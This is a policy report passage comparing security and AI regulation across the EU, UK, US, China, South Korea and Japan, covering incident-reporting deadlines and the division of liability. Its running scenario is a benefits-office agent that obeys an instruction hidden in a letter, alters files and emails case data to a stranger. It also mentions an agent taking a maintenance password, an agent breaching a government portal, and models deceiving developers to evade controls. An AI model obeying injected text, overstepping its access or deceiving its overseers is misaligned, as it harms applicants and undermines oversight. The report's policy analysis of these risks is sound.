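| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Article 15 for providers; human oversight and monitoring for deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
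| EU: NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, plus central government | Manage security risks, including suppliers' risks; report significant incidents | 18 October 2024, through national laws | €10 million or 2% for "essential" organisations; countries may go higher |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software | Report exploited vulnerabilities; design products securely from December 2027 | 11 September 2026 for reporting | €15 million or 2.5% |
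| EU and UK: GDPR | Almost anyone who handles personal data | Security that suits the risk; report breaches | 25 May 2018 | €10 million or 2% for these duties (£8.7 million or 2% in the UK) |
| UK: NIS Regulations | Operators of essential services and some digital services | Proportionate security measures; report incidents | 10 May 2018 | £17 million |
| US: federal information security law (FISMA) | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them | A security programme that uses NIST's catalogue of controls | 2002, revised 2014 | No fine |
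| US: New York's cybersecurity rules for finance | Banks, insurers and others with a state licence | A security programme, yearly certification, incident reports | 2017, stricter since 2023 | Regulator decides case by case |
| US: California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
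| China: Cybersecurity Law | Network operators, which include most organisations | Protect networks; report incidents | 2017; amendments since 1 January 2026 | 10 million yuan |
| China: interim measures on generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Lawful training data; security assessment for influential services | 15 August 2023 | Fines under other laws |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | AI businesses, with extra duties for the largest models and "high-impact" uses | Manage risks; provide human oversight of high-impact uses | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
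| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government measures | 1 September 2025 | None |

Most of these laws require ordinary security and do not address whether an AI agent can distinguish instructions from the other text it reads. The clearest exception already in force is the EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures could do harm on a large scale. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models and points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following the code helps developers show that they comply, but does not give them a presumption of conformity.

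Until December 2027, no EU law specifically requires the benefits agent to be robust. The GDPR requires the office to protect the personal data in its case files, and NIS2 may require it to manage security risks, depending on how national law classifies the office.

South Korea's act took effect earlier. It treats AI that decides who qualifies for public services as high-impact, so the supplier of a similar agent there already needs a risk management plan. But the largest fine is about €20,000, and the supplier would normally face it only for ignoring an order to correct the problem.

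China's amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI, but it mostly commits the state to supporting research and strengthening its monitoring of risks. The amendments affect companies more by raising fines for security failures in general. Chinese AI standards are more specific. A 2024 text from the national cybersecurity standards committee, which a later national standard builds on, sets pass marks for generative AI. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. These tests mainly cover forbidden content. A government can therefore set a pass mark if it accepts the weaknesses of testing with a fixed list of questions.

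### Bills in London and Washington

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the NIS Regulations to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and designated "critical suppliers". Many of its changes will need further regulations before they take effect, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains.

AI came into the bill late. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI-driven risk and loss of control. Narayan mentioned reporting near misses and learning from AI incidents, and argued that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against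 AI cyber threats* reports that consultation and secondary legislation will follow, so the details are still to come.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the amendment as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith fears that companies will respond by releasing models later in Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found that, compared with the US, releases were delayed or withheld for 7% of models in the UK and 11% in the EU.

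Such delays do harm, particularly to defenders who need the best models to find flaws. But the UK's figure was 7% without any such power over AI developers, so other laws or commercial reasons must have caused those delays. The lack of time for scrutiny is a stronger complaint, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments.

Others think the bill does too little. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that a House of Lords committee wanted the bill to have a wider scope and regulators to have enough resources to enforce the rules. The bill also excludes most public bodies, so a British benefits office would have no new duties, although its supplier might, as a managed service provider. The House of Lords is due to consider the latest changes on 7 December.

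Three main proposals in the US Congress would regulate frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
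| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with sponsors from both parties. That version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, could have displaced three existing state laws on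 frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

These proposals would do little about misread medical certificates. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is the most relevant to the benefits office, because it might cover an agent that takes a maintenance password and closes people's files. A power to block models also depends on having people to examine them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said of a similar blueprint that a requirement to assess models before release can be enforced only to the extent that the responsible agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry.

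### Permission without a licensing law

Some observers argue that the US already licenses frontier models, meaning that a developer needs the government's permission before release. The executive order of June 2026 asks for voluntary cooperation, but the government then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for 19 days. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not think this should become "the long-term default" but saw it as the best way to reach a wider release.

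The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took these two cases as proof that the order had set up a compulsory approval system. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Lee (2026) thought the second case settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was changing its policy for the whole industry. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

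The legal website Just Security argued against this reading. It said that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, that the president could not lawfully create one without authority from an existing or new law, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt by the administration to do so.

This describes the order well, but it matters less in practice. The government did not need the order to withdraw Anthropic's models, because export controls gave it a separate power. OpenAI limited its release although no court had ruled on whether the government could compel it to. A developer that needs government goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to comply with a request. The US therefore has something close to licensing for a handful of companies, but without published criteria.

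Those criteria would make licensing useful for security. A developer that knew it had to keep attackers' success rate below some limit, or keep a model's weights on isolated machines, could prepare for the review. At present, it can only guess what officials will object to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June withdrawal the worst kind of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach, which might suit developers better than leaving it informal.

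### One letter and several deadlines

Most binding security rules require organisations to report incidents. Suppose a hidden instruction in a letter makes the benefits agent change the addresses in 40 files and email 2,000 case files to a stranger. A clerk discovers this at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The table shows what each rule would require if the office and its supplier came under that country's law.

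| Rule | Who reports, and what triggers it | Deadline | Recipient | Would this attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for personal data, after a breach that is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | Yes, for the office |
| NIS2 | A covered organisation, after a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator | Probably, if the law covers the office |
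| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, when someone exploits a vulnerability in its product | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, for the supplier, if the agent counts as a product |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, after a serious incident such as an infringement of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | National market surveillance authority | Probably, from December 2027 |
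| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer, after a serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Probably not |
| UK bill, not yet law | A regulated provider, after a significant incident | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | Regulator and NCSC | Possibly, for the supplier |
| US securities rules | A listed company, after an incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it matters | The public, through a filing | Only if the supplier is listed and the damage is large |
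| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer, after a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State emergency services office, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | No |
| China's reporting measures | A network operator, after an incident above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure | Probably not, because it is too small |

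In the EU, the office would have until nine o'clock on Thursday to notify the data protection authority. The false addresses count as a breach, as do the leaked files, because the GDPR's definition includes unlawful alteration of data. If NIS2 covers the office, it must also send a warning by Tuesday morning. The supplier's 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act start when the supplier learns of the attack, so it helps if the office tells the supplier on Monday.

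One attack could therefore lead two organisations to write at least three sets of reports with different forms. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports, which would save the office's staff some time during a busy week.

Reporting an incident to an authority does not necessarily help the people who could limit the damage. The UK bill would also require a provider to identify customers whom the incident had probably harmed and keep them informed (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Without such a duty, the supplier might learn of an attack at one office and not warn the other 39. The warnings also have to be believable. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46% of UK adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. A letter asking benefit applicants to check their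 bank details would look a lot like fraud, so the office should include a telephone number they already know.

The rules work less well when there is no attacker. If the agent misreads thousands of redesigned medical certificates, nobody has breached security, so the GDPR's reporting duty probably does not apply. From December 2027, the AI Act might require a report if the errors infringe fundamental rights. The agent that took a maintenance password is also a difficult case. Most of the critical safety incidents defined in California's law involve actual death, injury or catastrophe, though the law also covers some models that deceive their developers to evade controls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act draft did not require actual harm but left out that kind of deception. An early warning system needs to cover both deception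 and incidents that cause no harm, because investigators would want to study failed attempts at deception.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that AI companies' voluntary reports have "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents.

After OpenAI documented the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, it took 29 days to tell Services Australia. A duty to report within 72 hours would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the earlier 54 days, when OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, whom Muncaster quotes, therefore wants any reporting duty to come with monitoring of agents while they run. Her company sells such monitoring, but the 54-day delay supports her argument.

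### Who can fix the agent, and who gets the blame

A duty is useful only if the organisation that has it can carry it out. The model's developer, the supplier that built the benefits agent and the office that uses it each control part of the system. Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will divide responsibility roughly as follows.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Where the AI Act puts the duty |
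|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed text in a letter | The developer to some extent; the supplier by limiting the agent's tools | Mainly the supplier |
| The agent could email strangers | The supplier by design; the office through permissions | The supplier must design the system securely and give instructions; the office must follow them |
| Clerks approved changes without reading them | The office | The office must assign competent people; the supplier must make oversight possible |
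| Nobody could reconstruct what happened | The supplier by building in logs; the office by keeping them | Both; the office must keep logs under its control for at least six months |

After the attack, the supplier could say that it had told the office, on page 40 of its instructions, to turn off outgoing email. The office could reply that the supplier's salesperson had demonstrated the agent answering applicants by email. Both could blame the developer, whose model could not distinguish a letter from an instruction. The developer would answer that it sells a general-purpose model and never recommended connecting it to case files.

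Under the AI Act, the supplier must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, so it cannot rely entirely on a warning that it should have known customers would ignore. But if the office makes a substantial modification to the agent, or sells it to other offices under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. A developer of a general-purpose model must give suppliers technical documentation, but the Act requires it to test the model against attack only if the model has systemic risk.

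Gardhouse and colleagues think this division suits agents badly, a difficulty they call the "many hands problem". The Act relies on providers to disclose information down the chain, but agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between developer, supplier and deployer. An experiment they recount shows how much the setting matters. Anthropic had an AI agent run a vending machine business, and after improvements it did much better in the company's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A benefits office may therefore learn little from a supplier's honest tests about how the agent will handle its particular applicants, and the supplier will not see the failures unless the office reports them.

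Penalties also differ between countries, because the AI Act lets each member state decide whether authorities can fine public bodies. In some countries, the benefits office could break its duties without being fined. An applicant whose rent payment was diverted may also have trouble recovering the money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It covers injury, property damage and some lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the diverted rent. The applicant would have to claim for those under national law.

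Other countries divide responsibility less precisely. South Korea's act distinguishes businesses that develop AI from those that build it into products and services. The UK bill would apply to suppliers through their role in essential services. In the US, contracts and general consumer law mostly determine who is responsible outside the regulated sectors. Wherever the office is, its contract should specify who must provide logs, how quickly, and who may switch the agent off. A sensible default is to give each duty to whoever can carry it out most cheaply, so the supplier would remove tools from the model and the office would send confirmation letters.

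### How many organisations follow voluntary codes

The best UK figures come from ordinary cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, is a government-backed certificate for basic controls such as updating software and limiting access. Ten years later, the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey found that about 12% of businesses had heard of it and 3% reported following it. In October 2025 ministers wrote to the heads of Britain's 350 largest listed companies asking them, among other things, to require the certificate from their suppliers, according to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*.

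Organisations that adopt Cyber Essentials seem to benefit. The government cites insurance data showing 92% fewer claims from organisations with the scheme's controls in place. Careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference. Even so, low take-up looks like a bigger problem than weak content.

AI companies are few and well known, so more of them sign up. Most large American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But that code helps companies comply with a binding law, so they have more reason to sign it than a purely voluntary code.

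AI companies have a mixed record on voluntary promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a zero means that outsiders had no evidence the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the weights were unprotected, because a company may reasonably keep quiet about its defences.

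Companies did better on a promise that anyone could check. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and afterwards, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By the end of 2025, METR had found published frameworks from 12. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus on such frameworks is emerging among regulators. California's law makes large developers liable to fines if they break their own framework. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

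Governments can also improve security by doing some of the work themselves. Two British pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 government departments, according to Narayan. Muncaster reports that a central monitoring service helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These results required neither a new law nor a voluntary code, although ministers can direct departments in a way they cannot direct private companies.

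### Whether binding rules have reduced incidents

Most of the evidence on NIS, the EU's first general cybersecurity law, concerns the effort organisations put into security. The British government's 2022 review found that the rules had led organisations to improve their security, but it relied heavily on self-reported information and could not measure how many incidents the rules had prevented. *NIS Investments 2024*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that security took 9% of the surveyed organisations' IT budgets, up 1.9 percentage points from 2022. Ransomware may have contributed as much to that rise as the law did. About 89% of the organisations expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS2.

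Spending is easier to measure than the number of attacks prevented. A reporting duty also increases the number of known incidents, so a successful law may appear to make security worse. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing firms just above and just below NIS2's usual threshold of 50 employees, using insurance claims instead of official reports. The official reviews do not attempt anything similar.

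There is better evidence for one kind of binding rule, laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. American states passed these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states before and after. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, but it is a reduction in actual harm to people, and a duty to notify costs much less than a full security programme.

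The best empirical argument for letting organisations choose their own defences comes from *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014). It found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before suffering a breach had fewer failures later, but that the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. A hospital that chooses its own measures presumably puts them where it is weakest, while one that is following a rule may buy whatever satisfies the inspector.

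The closest precedent for AI may be the security of smart devices such as cameras and doorbells. Britain published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a standard, as it later did with the British code for AI. One guideline asked manufacturers to publish a way for researchers to report vulnerabilities. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation found that about 10% of manufacturers worldwide did this in 2018 and only 24% in 2023, after five years of voluntary guidance. Britain made it compulsory for products sold there in April 2024, and the next survey found 36%. Other countries were preparing their own rules, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the British law, and publishing a contact address does not prove that a manufacturer's devices are hard to hack.

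Britain made only three of the 13 guidelines compulsory at first. Manufacturers had to provide the contact address, stop using universal default passwords and state how long they would provide security updates. An inspector can check all three in minutes without judging how secure a device is overall.

Nobody can yet measure what Article 15 achieves, since it does not apply for another year, and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. Legislators who want to act sooner could choose duties for agents as Britain did for cameras. They could require a separate account for each agent, logs that the agent cannot edit, and a warning to every customer within 72 hours of discovering an attack. An inspector at the benefits office could check the first two in a morning, but a legal limit on how often a letter may fool the agent would need a test that nobody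 has managed to write.
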